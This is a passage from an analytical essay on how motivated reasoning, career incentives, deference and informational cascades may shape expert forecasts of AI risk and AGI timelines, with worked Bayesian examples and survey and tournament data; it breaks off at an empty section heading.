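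A related claim is that reading a balanced set of arguments drives both sides further apart, an effect called attitude polarisation. Taber and Lodge found it among the most knowledgeable students in their study, whose views on affirmative action became about 27% more extreme after they rated the arguments. But they acknowledged that several earlier studies had failed to find it when researchers measured attitudes directly before and after. Polarisation probably occurs in some conditions, but people don't normally polarise when they read both sides.

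The claim that expertise makes bias worse matters more for AI forecasts. The idea is that knowledgeable people have more material for defending what they already believe. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the students who knew most about politics usually showed the most bias, and they chose like-minded sources 70–75% of the time. But the groups compared had about 20 students each, and the pattern didn't always hold. In the first experiment, the least knowledgeable third were about as biased as the most knowledgeable third when rating arguments about gun control.

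The psychologist Dan Kahan similarly reported that people who were good with numbers used the skill selectively on politically charged data, but that result has not replicated. *Bayesian or biased?* compared how people changed their political beliefs with how an unbiased reasoner would have changed them. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the unbiased standard, and there was little sign that their skill magnified political bias.

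Analytic skill is different from knowledge of a subject, so this doesn't prove that knowledge is harmless. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think that expertise makes AI experts more biased than other people, or that it protects them from bias. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that expert intuition is reliable when the environment is regular and the expert gets plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback, as chess players do. People forecasting the first superintelligence have almost none of this.

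### Bias, or a reasonable prior?

Most of these experiments have a deeper problem. People with different beliefs *should* sometimes treat the same evidence differently, even if they have no preference about the answer.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a claim is true and hears about a new study of it. They think the study has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and a 20% chance of being worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss.

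- If the study supports the claim, the probability that it is sound rises to (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 88%.
- If it contradicts the claim, the probability that it is sound falls to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 44%.

This person has only applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, but in an experiment they would look biased because they trust the agreeable study twice as much as the disagreeable one. They still take contrary evidence seriously, since a contradictory result would cut their confidence in the claim from 90% to 50%. Whether they are being reasonable depends on whether they had good grounds for the original 90%.

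*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) uses a standard model of someone who wants both to be accurate and to reach a certain conclusion. It shows that such a person always has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with different starting beliefs and no preferred conclusion who would end up believing exactly the same thing after any evidence.

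Suppose Anna starts at 50% that alignment will be easy, or odds of 1 to 1. She sees evidence that favours "easy" by 3 to 1, and her hopes double the odds, so she ends up at 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or 86%. Ben has no preference but starts at 2 to 1, and the same evidence also takes him to 6 to 1. Because multiplication gives the same answer in any order, nobody can tell from their responses to this evidence, or to any that follows, whether the factor of 2 comes from a wish or a starting belief.

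Comparing how optimists and pessimists respond to the same AI news therefore can't show that either group is engaged in motivated reasoning. Even if reasonable updating from different priors can explain someone's beliefs, their wishes may still have influenced them.

Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- **Remove the information.** *The Fake News Effect* (2020) gives people messages that an unbiased reasoner would learn nothing from. Participants first give an estimate that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then hear that the true answer is higher, or lower, from a source that may be lying, and judge whether it is. By their own account both messages were equally likely, so any tendency to trust the pleasant one must come from something other than their starting beliefs.
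- **Assign the motive at random.** Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) gave people a personality test and told them, falsely and at random, that their character matched that of a particular nation. Even this flimsy attachment produced a small but clear bias.
- **Measure beliefs and preferences separately.** Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of Preferences and Priors*, asked people what they expected a study to find as well as what they wanted. Both affected how people rated the study's methods.
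- **Change the order.** The order of the evidence shouldn't affect an unbiased reasoner's final belief. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, vary when people learn which party endorses a ballot proposal, to see whether the endorsement changes how they process other information.

Randomly assigning motives is the most direct solution, but it is hard to do well. Someone who hears that they are likely to die early gains a motive to doubt the news, but may also have good reason to doubt it. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has yet changed people's political motives without changing other things too. The experiments make it likely that motives account for part of the bias, but they don't show how much.

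Researchers could use the first design with AI forecasters almost unchanged. They could ask forecasters for their median estimate of an existing benchmark score they haven't seen, tell them the true score is higher or lower than that, and compare how readily optimists and pessimists believe each message.

### Multiplying eight small biases

Motivated reasoning has modest effects in the laboratory, but thinking about AI risk takes many steps. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who previously studied the brain mechanisms behind cognitive bias, proposed in 2026 that the small biases compound across these steps. His model has four: choosing how to frame the question, selecting evidence, evaluating it and remembering it. He counts each step twice, once for a person's own bias and once for the bias they pick up from people they trust.

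Herd expresses each bias as a *Bayes factor*, a number that multiplies the odds. For example, a factor of 1.10 turns even odds into 1.10 to 1. He gives figures for several kinds of thinker, including a careful one who looks at evidence from all sides but is attached to a favourite framing and pays little attention to motivated reasoning.

| Step | Own bias | Bias from trusted people | Basis for the figures |
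|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guesses |
| Selecting evidence | 1.10 | 1.10 | Reduced from about 1.9 and 2 for a typical thinker |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Studies of ratings, roughly converted |
| Remembering evidence | 1.10 | 1.10 | Memory studies with mixed results, and a guess |
| Product of the column | 1.69 | 1.69 | |

Multiplying all eight gives 2.87, which Herd reports as 2.86 because he cuts off decimals instead of rounding. He then allows for the biases not all pushing the same way. He guesses a correlation of 0.7 and keeps 70% of the amount by which the factor exceeds 1:

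1 + 0.7 × (2.86 − 1) ≈ 2.30

If the evidence warrants 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 2.3:1, and the careful thinker ends up at 2.3 / 3.3 ≈ 69.7%, which Herd gives as 69%. He gets 58% for someone who works very hard to correct their biases, 86% for a typical thinker, and 97% for a highly motivated person in an echo chamber.

The arithmetic is sound apart from the rounding, but the inputs are much less reliable. Herd calls them very rough and invites people to replace them. The two framing figures affect the result most, and he found no study close enough to base them on. Without them, the careful thinker would reach 61% instead of 70%. Dropping the two memory figures as well, which seems reasonable since that evidence is so inconsistent, lowers the estimate to 58%.

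Framing could also matter more than Herd assumes. His example is the contrast between Carlsmith's list and Soares's. In the earlier calculation, switching between those two structures moved p(doom) from 5% to 95%, far more than a factor of 1.25 would. But an expert who knows both structures can try each, and Herd's lower figure assumes that careful people do this at least some of the time.

The conversion from laboratory results to Bayes factors is another weak point. Herd takes studies in which people rated welcome evidence about 12% more highly and turns this into a factor of 1.12, but the right factor depends on how much evidence there is. Suppose the arguments on each side would, taken alone, shift the odds by 10 to 1, so that together they should cancel out. Someone who gives 12% too much weight to one side would instead multiply the odds by 10^1.12 / 10, or about 1.32. The factor would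 be about 1.74 if each side's arguments were worth 100 to 1, and 1.09 if they were worth only 2 to 1. A small bias can therefore distort the odds more when there is a lot of strong evidence on both sides, provided it affects all of the evidence.

Multiplying the effects of the steps may also count the same bias more than once. When students in Taber and Lodge's study rated an unwelcome argument, they were also calling objections to mind, so the measured bias in evaluation already includes some bias in selection and memory.

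### Testing the other assumptions

Herd improvised his adjustment for correlation. His formula gives a factor of exactly 1, meaning no distortion, when the correlation is zero. But biases in random directions wouldn't cancel perfectly for each person, just as eight coin tosses don't always give four heads.

A more standard method treats each bias as a push up or down on the logarithm of the odds and calculates the typical size of the total (its root mean square). If the biases are uncorrelated, they typically multiply or divide the odds by about 1.5, which turns 50% into 60% or 40%. If their correlation is 0.7, the factor is about 2.5, which turns 50% into 71% or 29%. Herd's answer of about 70% therefore still holds under this better method, as long as the correlation is as high as 0.7.

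The correlation of 0.7 is a guess, and Herd thinks it is on the low side. That figure seems plausible for someone who hopes AI will go well, expects it to, and has mostly hopeful friends. It is less plausible for a pessimist who hopes to be wrong, or for a safety researcher at an AI company whose friends and employer hold opposite views. Their biases may partly cancel out.

The model also leaves out critics, who could correct a person's mistakes between framing and conclusion. If critics undid half of the distortion, measured on the logarithmic scale, the factor would fall from 2.30 to about 1.52 and the careful thinker would end up at 60%. How much critics can help depends on whether evidence can settle the dispute. They can quickly correct a false claim about a benchmark score, but they have much less evidence to work with when the claim is about how a superintelligence would behave. Herd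 also leaves out people copying one another's conclusions, which could make the total effect larger.

As a partial check, Herd points to large gaps between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions, such as a 57-point gap on whether the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. His careful thinkers would differ by about 40 points if they leaned opposite ways, and his typical thinkers by more than 70, so gaps of this size are possible. But the two parties' supporters also trust different news sources and start from different beliefs, so the comparison can't show that Herd's eight steps caused the gap. Little's result makes it especially hard to say how much of the gap comes from motives.

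### Overconfidence on both sides

Herd's eight factors multiply the odds a person gives to whatever conclusion they are attached to, whether optimistic or pessimistic. If the evidence warrants a 50% chance of a good outcome, a careful person attached to optimism would estimate 70%, and an equally careful person attached to pessimism would estimate 30%. Both would be overconfident, and each could point to real flaws in the other's reasoning.

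If the evidence warrants a lower p(doom), such as 10%, the same bias could shift the odds by a factor of 2.30, lowering the estimate to about 5% or raising it to about 20%. That covers much of the disagreement among moderate forecasters, but a bias of this size is far too small to explain the gap between Carlsmith's later estimate of over 10% and Soares's of above 90%. The odds at 90% are 81 times the odds at 10%, whereas two careful thinkers with opposite biases would differ by a factor of only about 5.3 (2.30 × 2.30). Either at least one of Carlsmith and Soares was much more biased than Herd's careful thinker, or most of their disagreement has another source, such as different views of what happens by default.

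A whole field's average estimate depends on how many people lean each way, which the psychology of motivated reasoning does not determine. If equal numbers leaned towards optimism and pessimism, the average in the 50% example would still be 50%, even though everyone was wrong. If four-fifths leaned towards optimism, the average would be 62%.

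## Whose interests push which way, and what that proves

Most experts have several interests in the answer, some favoring a low estimate and others a high one, which makes it harder to tell which way a group leans. The table lists what each group might gain from a low or high estimate. The entries are plausible guesses, and nobody has measured how much each interest influences forecasts.

| Group | Reasons to play the risk down | Reasons to play it up |
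|---|---|---|
| Laboratory founders and staff | Revenue and shares; fear of regulation; not wanting to see their own work as dangerous | Danger makes the product sound powerful; strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more |
| Academic AI researchers | The reputation of their field; rivalry with safety research for attention | Grants for safety work; a reason to criticise companies that have far more computing power |
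| AI safety researchers | They want to live; many love technology; they want their own methods to work; some work for laboratories | Jobs and status depend on there being a danger; loyalty to friends; years of public warnings |
| Superforecasters | A reputation for seeing through hype | Worry about AI creates paid forecasting work; nobody wants to miss the biggest event in history |
| Public critics of doom | An audience that expects scepticism; fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Many want tighter control of AI companies, and a risk of extinction would be a strong argument for it |

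The most convenient p(doom) for a safety researcher's career is high enough that the danger is serious but low enough that research like theirs can reduce it. Their work would be hopeless at 99.9% and unnecessary at 0.01%. Good news can also be painful for them, because it may mean that their projects mattered less than they thought or that people they admire reasoned badly. Yet many of them have looked forward to advanced AI for years, partly for the diseases it might cure, and would love to be able to say it was safe to build.

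Superforecasters have less money at stake, but they have an interest in defending their habit of predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. That prediction is usually right, and it was right on many of the questions that earned them their reputations, so the habit is a bias only if AI turns out to be an exception.

### Four months of paid argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought two of these groups together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped they would converge on good forecasts. The groups didn't converge on most of the risks.

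| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |

For AI, the organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, although the organisers paid bonuses for persuading others.

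Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be more puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians than if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that the outcome would embarrass them. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts would be.

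The contrast between short and long forecasts could just as well come from honest reasoning. Someone who expects the danger to come from machines that don't exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to explain this way why the worried participants misjudged other people's forecasts, because knowing more about AI shouldn't make anyone worse at guessing what other participants think. Perhaps they spent much of their time with people who agreed with them.

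The prize money also put little direct pressure on anyone's own estimate of extinction. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay participants, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's answers, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of the risk. That might be a sign of better judgement, but superforecasters beat experts at this mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often talk to each other.

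Participants have given more mundane reasons for the deadlock. One, whose team had about a dozen members with mostly anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the arguments ended because one side had left. Under these conditions, people could easily fail to agree even if none of them had a stake in the answer. A later section covers a smaller discussion that the Forecasting Research Institute later tried among 22 people who disagreed.

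### Does career interest explain the gap?

The results started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one commenter wrote that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the dangers. Others objected on several grounds:

- The tournament recruited experts on AI in general. One commenter thought many of them had considered extinction no more than a typical AI researcher has, though he later became less sure of this.
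- Safety research is a poor way to become rich or famous, and people with the right skills can find work elsewhere. The critic answered that their job security and their status still depend on the risk being high.
- The accusation is too easy to vary. AI developers gain from playing the risk down, and the same story about careers would fit experts on nuclear war or climate change.

The last objection seems the strongest. If the experts had given lower estimates than the superforecasters, somebody could have blamed the AI industry's profits, so the gap alone isn't evidence for either explanation. But the critic's point about status is also reasonable, and the fact that other jobs pay better doesn't answer it.

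The estimates may also reflect how people came to be in each group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* makes a similar point about those leaders, who have their jobs partly because they are worried. Another commenter noted that selection could also have lowered the superforecasters' median, if the forecasters most worried about AI had already left to work on safety.

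Other results from the tournament are a better test of whether careers bias forecasts than the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. Nuclear experts' estimates of extinction from nuclear weapons were higher than the superforecasters' by about the same ratio as AI experts' estimates were for AI. That would fit a general tendency for specialists to exaggerate the danger they study. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. A job in AI safety gives people no reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war, and might give them a reason to play it down, since the two causes compete for donors. Something broader than careers, such as temperament or a reluctance to write down very small numbers, probably explains part of the disagreement.

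The superforecasters don't seem determined to dismiss the risk from AI either. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI. People can evidently think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and still want more work on preventing it.

Some good forecasters give high estimates. In September 2022, 13 members of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that had underestimated progress on MATH, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe. This isn't directly comparable with 0.38%, because a takeover needn't kill everyone. But it suggests that people can arrive at a high estimate without a career in AI safety. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

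A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, this raised the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts. The experts' median was still six times as high, down from about nine, so most of the gap in relative terms concerns what AGI would do rather than whether it is coming. There is less evidence to settle what AGI would do, which leaves more room for motives to influence forecasts on both sides, but also for honest disagreement.

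### Industry and university answers compared

If financial interest lowers people's estimates of risk, AI researchers in industry should be less worried than those at universities. Field published each group's average answers to his survey, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
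| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated, as the theory predicts. But academics were more dismissive on the other three statements, and industry respondents were even less likely than safety researchers to call safety work a waste of time.

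The differences between industry and academia don't mean much because the groups were so small. Judging by their decimals, these averages come from about 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers. With groups that small, the industry and academic averages on the first statement would typically differ by about 0.36 points by chance alone, and the actual difference is 0.30. The 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics is far too large to be due to chance, though selection alone could explain it. "Industry" is also a loose category, which can cover both an engineer who builds fraud detection for a bank and an early OpenAI employee with much more at stake.

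A much larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), drew 4,260 responses in summer 2024, about three-quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, while 36% of the public saw no positive impact.

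We'd expect this if working on AI made people fonder of it, but we'd also expect it if people who think AI is useless choose other careers, as they presumably do. The answers about harm fit the first explanation less well, because researchers and the public most often picked the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. If researchers were protecting their field, they would probably have played these down too.

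When O'Donovan's team asked respondents for their single biggest worry, only 3% named existential risks, 4% named problems with alignment and control, and 5% named hype. This is consistent with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A researcher can give those odds and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading.

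O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in a technology they assess. This is sensible, but it also applies to them. Their department studies science, technology and society, and they conclude that policymakers should work on AI's social risks instead of speculating about future ones. Their data may be good, but they chose a question that suits this conclusion, just as AI Impacts chose one that suits its own concerns.

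### Warnings from people who build AI

People seldom say things that harm their own interests unless they believe them, so a warning about AI from someone who sells it should carry extra weight. There are many such warnings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published p(doom) figures, including 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 10–30% for Elon Musk, who founded xAI. The people giving these estimates don't all mean the same thing by doom.

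The usual reply is that warning of catastrophe helps AI companies attract investors, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Warnings also help a company recruit researchers who care about safety, and may encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Musk has indicated that he takes part in the AI race because he believes superintelligence would be built without him anyway. Someone who believes this, and trusts himself more than his rivals, can treat a high p(doom) as a reason to build AI faster, so his warnings may not go against his interests.

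Altman's warning is somewhat harder to dismiss as advertising because he wrote it in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. In general, an executive's warning is more credible if it came before the executive had a motive to exaggerate, or if it involved a sacrifice. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably better evidence of how concerned the company is than any interview could be, because it delayed a product that customers would have paid for.

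The laboratory employees who signed the warning "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 risked annoying the managers who decide on their promotions, and a slower industry could reduce the value of any shares they own. But signing may also have won them the respect of friends and colleagues who worry about AI, and it is easier to sign when close colleagues have done so too. Their warning seems to be better evidence than a chief executive's, though they also had personal reasons to give it.

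Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and their reputations give all three the same reason to want that work to be good for the world. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Hinton's p(doom) at 10–20%, Bengio's at 20% and LeCun's below 0.01%, so this shared interest didn't determine what they believe. They also differ in other ways, including their employers. LeCun spent years leading AI research at Meta, while Hinton left Google in 2023, partly so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

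Some optimists have also spoken against their interests, as Garriga-Alonso did when he left his job in AI safety. A safety researcher who says the problem is mostly solved weakens the case for funding him, so his reassurance deserves the same extra weight as a warning from an AI company's employee.

### How much to discount an interested witness

A motive for making a claim weakens it as evidence, because the person might have said the same thing even if it were false, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much weaker the evidence is. The weight of a warning is the probability that the expert would give it if the risk were high, divided by the probability that they would give it if the risk were low. The table shows this for four imaginary experts, with invented probabilities, and for a listener who initially thinks there is a 10% chance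 that the risk is high.

| Expert | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Warning multiplies the odds by | Listener's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No motive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| Gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Gains from calm | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% |
| Always warns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |

A warning from an expert who has a motive to warn still raises the listener's estimate, but by less than a disinterested expert's would. If the expert would warn whatever the risk, the estimate stays at 10%. A warning should lower the estimate only if the expert is *more* likely to give it when the risk is low. Someone who lowers their p(doom) because they distrust the experts giving warnings is therefore making a mistake, unless they had previously given those experts too much weight.

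Reassurance works the same way. If the expert who gains from alarm says the risk is low, the odds of high risk fall by a factor of four (0.1 / 0.4), the same as if the expert with no motive said so (0.2 / 0.8). If the expert who gains from calm says so, the odds fall by only about half (0.5 / 0.95). By these numbers, Garriga-Alonso's change of mind should move us more than the same opinion from a company's head of marketing.

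We usually don't know whether a motive has affected someone. If an expert is equally likely to be the first or second kind in the table, the probabilities of a warning average 0.85 and 0.4, and the warning multiplies the odds by about 2.1. This is closer to 1.5 than to 4, so even a suspicion of bias greatly reduces the warning's weight.

Each additional expert adds less evidence when the experts share the same incentives. Ten independent warnings that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by about 58. But if all ten experts work in one field and gain from alarm in the same way, their errors are probably correlated, and the true factor could be much closer to 1.5. The same applies to ten reassuring engineers who own shares in one company.

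A forecaster's interests are a reason to discount claims we accept on their word, but not arguments we can check for ourselves. Hubinger argues, for example, that training AI on long real-world tasks will reward it for seeking power, and this argument is equally strong whoever pays his salary. But his estimate of 20–25% for this kind of failure doesn't come from a calculation, so a reader who adopts it is trusting his judgement, and it's fair to consider what might have influenced that judgement.

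Motives can also affect which arguments people present. A lawyer may make only valid points and still mislead a jury by leaving out the rest. Readers can correct for this by looking for the best case on the other side, but the lawyer's points are no less valid because the lawyer was paid to make them. Most published p(doom) estimates combine an argument that readers can check with a number they have to take on trust, so a critic who has shown only that the forecaster has a motive still has to answer the argument.

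## Deference and anchoring in timeline estimates

People *defer* when they adopt a forecast because they trust the forecaster, without having followed the argument behind it. Nearly everyone who has an AI timeline defers to somebody, since working one out from scratch can take months. Deferring isn't a bias in itself, but it causes trouble when people forget whose estimate they are repeating, or when listeners mistake a repeated estimate for an independent one.

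### Whom people follow

In October 2022 Sam Clarke ran a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites that share many readers, asking people whose AI timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The 91 respondents were volunteers, so they may not be typical even of those websites' readers. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) report in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, and "myself". Each was at least twice as common as the third most common answer.

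Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone lower on the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Clarke and McCaffary then grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy cluster, along with Cotra's 2020 report on timelines, and Yudkowsky in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may therefore have been citing little more than one line of reasoning.

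People probably defer more than their answers show. One commenter on the results suspected that some of the less popular names on the list were following the popular ones. The same commenter noted that it is "cool" to have your own view, which may have led more people to answer "myself". Another suggested reading the results as a list of whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent, who thought they had probably answered "myself", admitted that their view came partly from spending time with a group of people and picking up their beliefs. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they needed to think about a borrowed view before counting it as their own.

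Staff at Epoch AI divided their trust differently when they combined five forecasts that rested mainly on people's judgement.

| Forecast | Weight | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 2059 |

The three most heavily weighted forecasts are within four years of one another, but they may not be independent, since Samotsvety's members and Metaculus users could read Cotra's work and each other's forecasts. A reader commenting on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were.

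Nobody seems to have repeated Clarke's survey, so the best newer evidence comes from individuals who have kept records of their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given over the years.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
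| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |

Lifland moved almost the whole distance, much of it in response to evidence. He had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and GPT-4 and the results on RE-Bench were also better than he expected. But he says his 2021 date was roughly Karnofsky's, his 2024 date may have been partly influenced by a revision of Cotra's, and he moved to 2035 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Few forecasters are this candid, and his account suggests that even someone who builds his own models is influenced by colleagues' dates.

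Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland now tend to revise their timelines together. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This is reasonable, since they share a model and see the same news, but their agreement shouldn't count as two separate findings.

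### Counting one opinion three times

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that most of what people know about timelines comes from the same ten or so people, and that everyone else updates on one another's views as if each person had reached them independently.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that AGI will arrive before 2035. Forecaster A has studied the question and found evidence that favours "before 2035" by 3 to 1. B and C haven't studied it, but they trust A.

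- A's evidence takes A from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%.
- B and C adopt A's view and also say 75%.
- The reader hears three people say 75%, treats them as independent, and multiplies 3 × 3 × 3 to get 27:1, or 96%.

The correct answer is still 75%, because B and C have added no evidence. The reader now sees a 4% chance of being wrong when the chance is really 25%. If B had checked A's work and would probably have noticed a mistake, B's agreement would be some evidence that A was right. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1, for example, would raise the odds from 3:1 to 4.5:1, or 82%.

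People can make this mistake even when they ask for reasons. A commenter under Clarke's post pointed out that someone who hears "AI is *N* years away because of these technical facts" may think they are weighing the facts, when they are mostly trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the strongest facts against that estimate.

As the earlier example of 100 forecasters showed, correlated errors also make averages less accurate. If *n* forecasters are equally good, and any two of their errors have a correlation of *r*, then averaging them is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

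effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Fifty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 50 / 25.5, or about two.

| Forecasters | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand forecasters count as only about two independent ones. Unequal weights lower it further. With the weights above, Epoch AI's five forecasts would count as 3.8 equally weighted independent forecasts if their errors were uncorrelated, and about 1.6 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

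Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors about AGI dates are, because measuring this would require many resolved forecasts. Similar answers don't prove that the correlation is high, since forecasters who are all correct will also agree. But a correlation close to zero is hard to believe, because the errors on test scores described earlier mostly went in the same direction, and the most popular sources in Clarke's survey came from a small community.

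### How a crowd can follow two people

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can end up copying one another even when most of them have evidence of their own. In a simple version, forecasters say one after another whether AGI will come before or after 2040, and each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way two times out of three.

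1. The first forecaster has nothing else to go on and follows their own evidence.
2. The second compares the first forecaster's answer with their own evidence. If the two conflict, it is a tie, and we can assume that they stick with their own.
3. If the first two agree, the third should copy them whatever their own evidence suggests, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have copied anyway and so learns nothing from the third's answer. The fourth also copies, as does everyone after that.

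If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start again. Any given pair has a 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong, so a cascade, which starts with the first pair to agree, is wrong one time in five. Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong one time in three, so each individual does better by copying. But if 51 people had reported their own evidence and taken a majority vote, the group would have been wrong less than 1% of the time.

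In the 1990s, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students play a similar game in a laboratory, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

AI forecasting fits the model imperfectly. Forecasters usually give a year or a probability, which reveals more than a choice between two options. If the first two people say 2038 and the third has contrary evidence and says 2042, the fourth can learn from that. The model fits better when people describe forecasts only as "short timelines" or "long timelines", or repeat a number without saying where they got it.

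A commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had also heard it from others, and traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen or so people had all been repeating one man's prediction, which came true about a year later.

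Bikhchandani and his colleagues pointed out that a cascade resting on two people's evidence is also fragile, because a modest amount of new public evidence can outweigh it. This fragility might help explain why timelines move so abruptly. Ord (2026) reports in *Broad timelines* that the average waiting time for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. But ChatGPT and its successors were dramatic evidence, and independent forecasters might have moved just as fast.

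### Does seeing other people's answers help?

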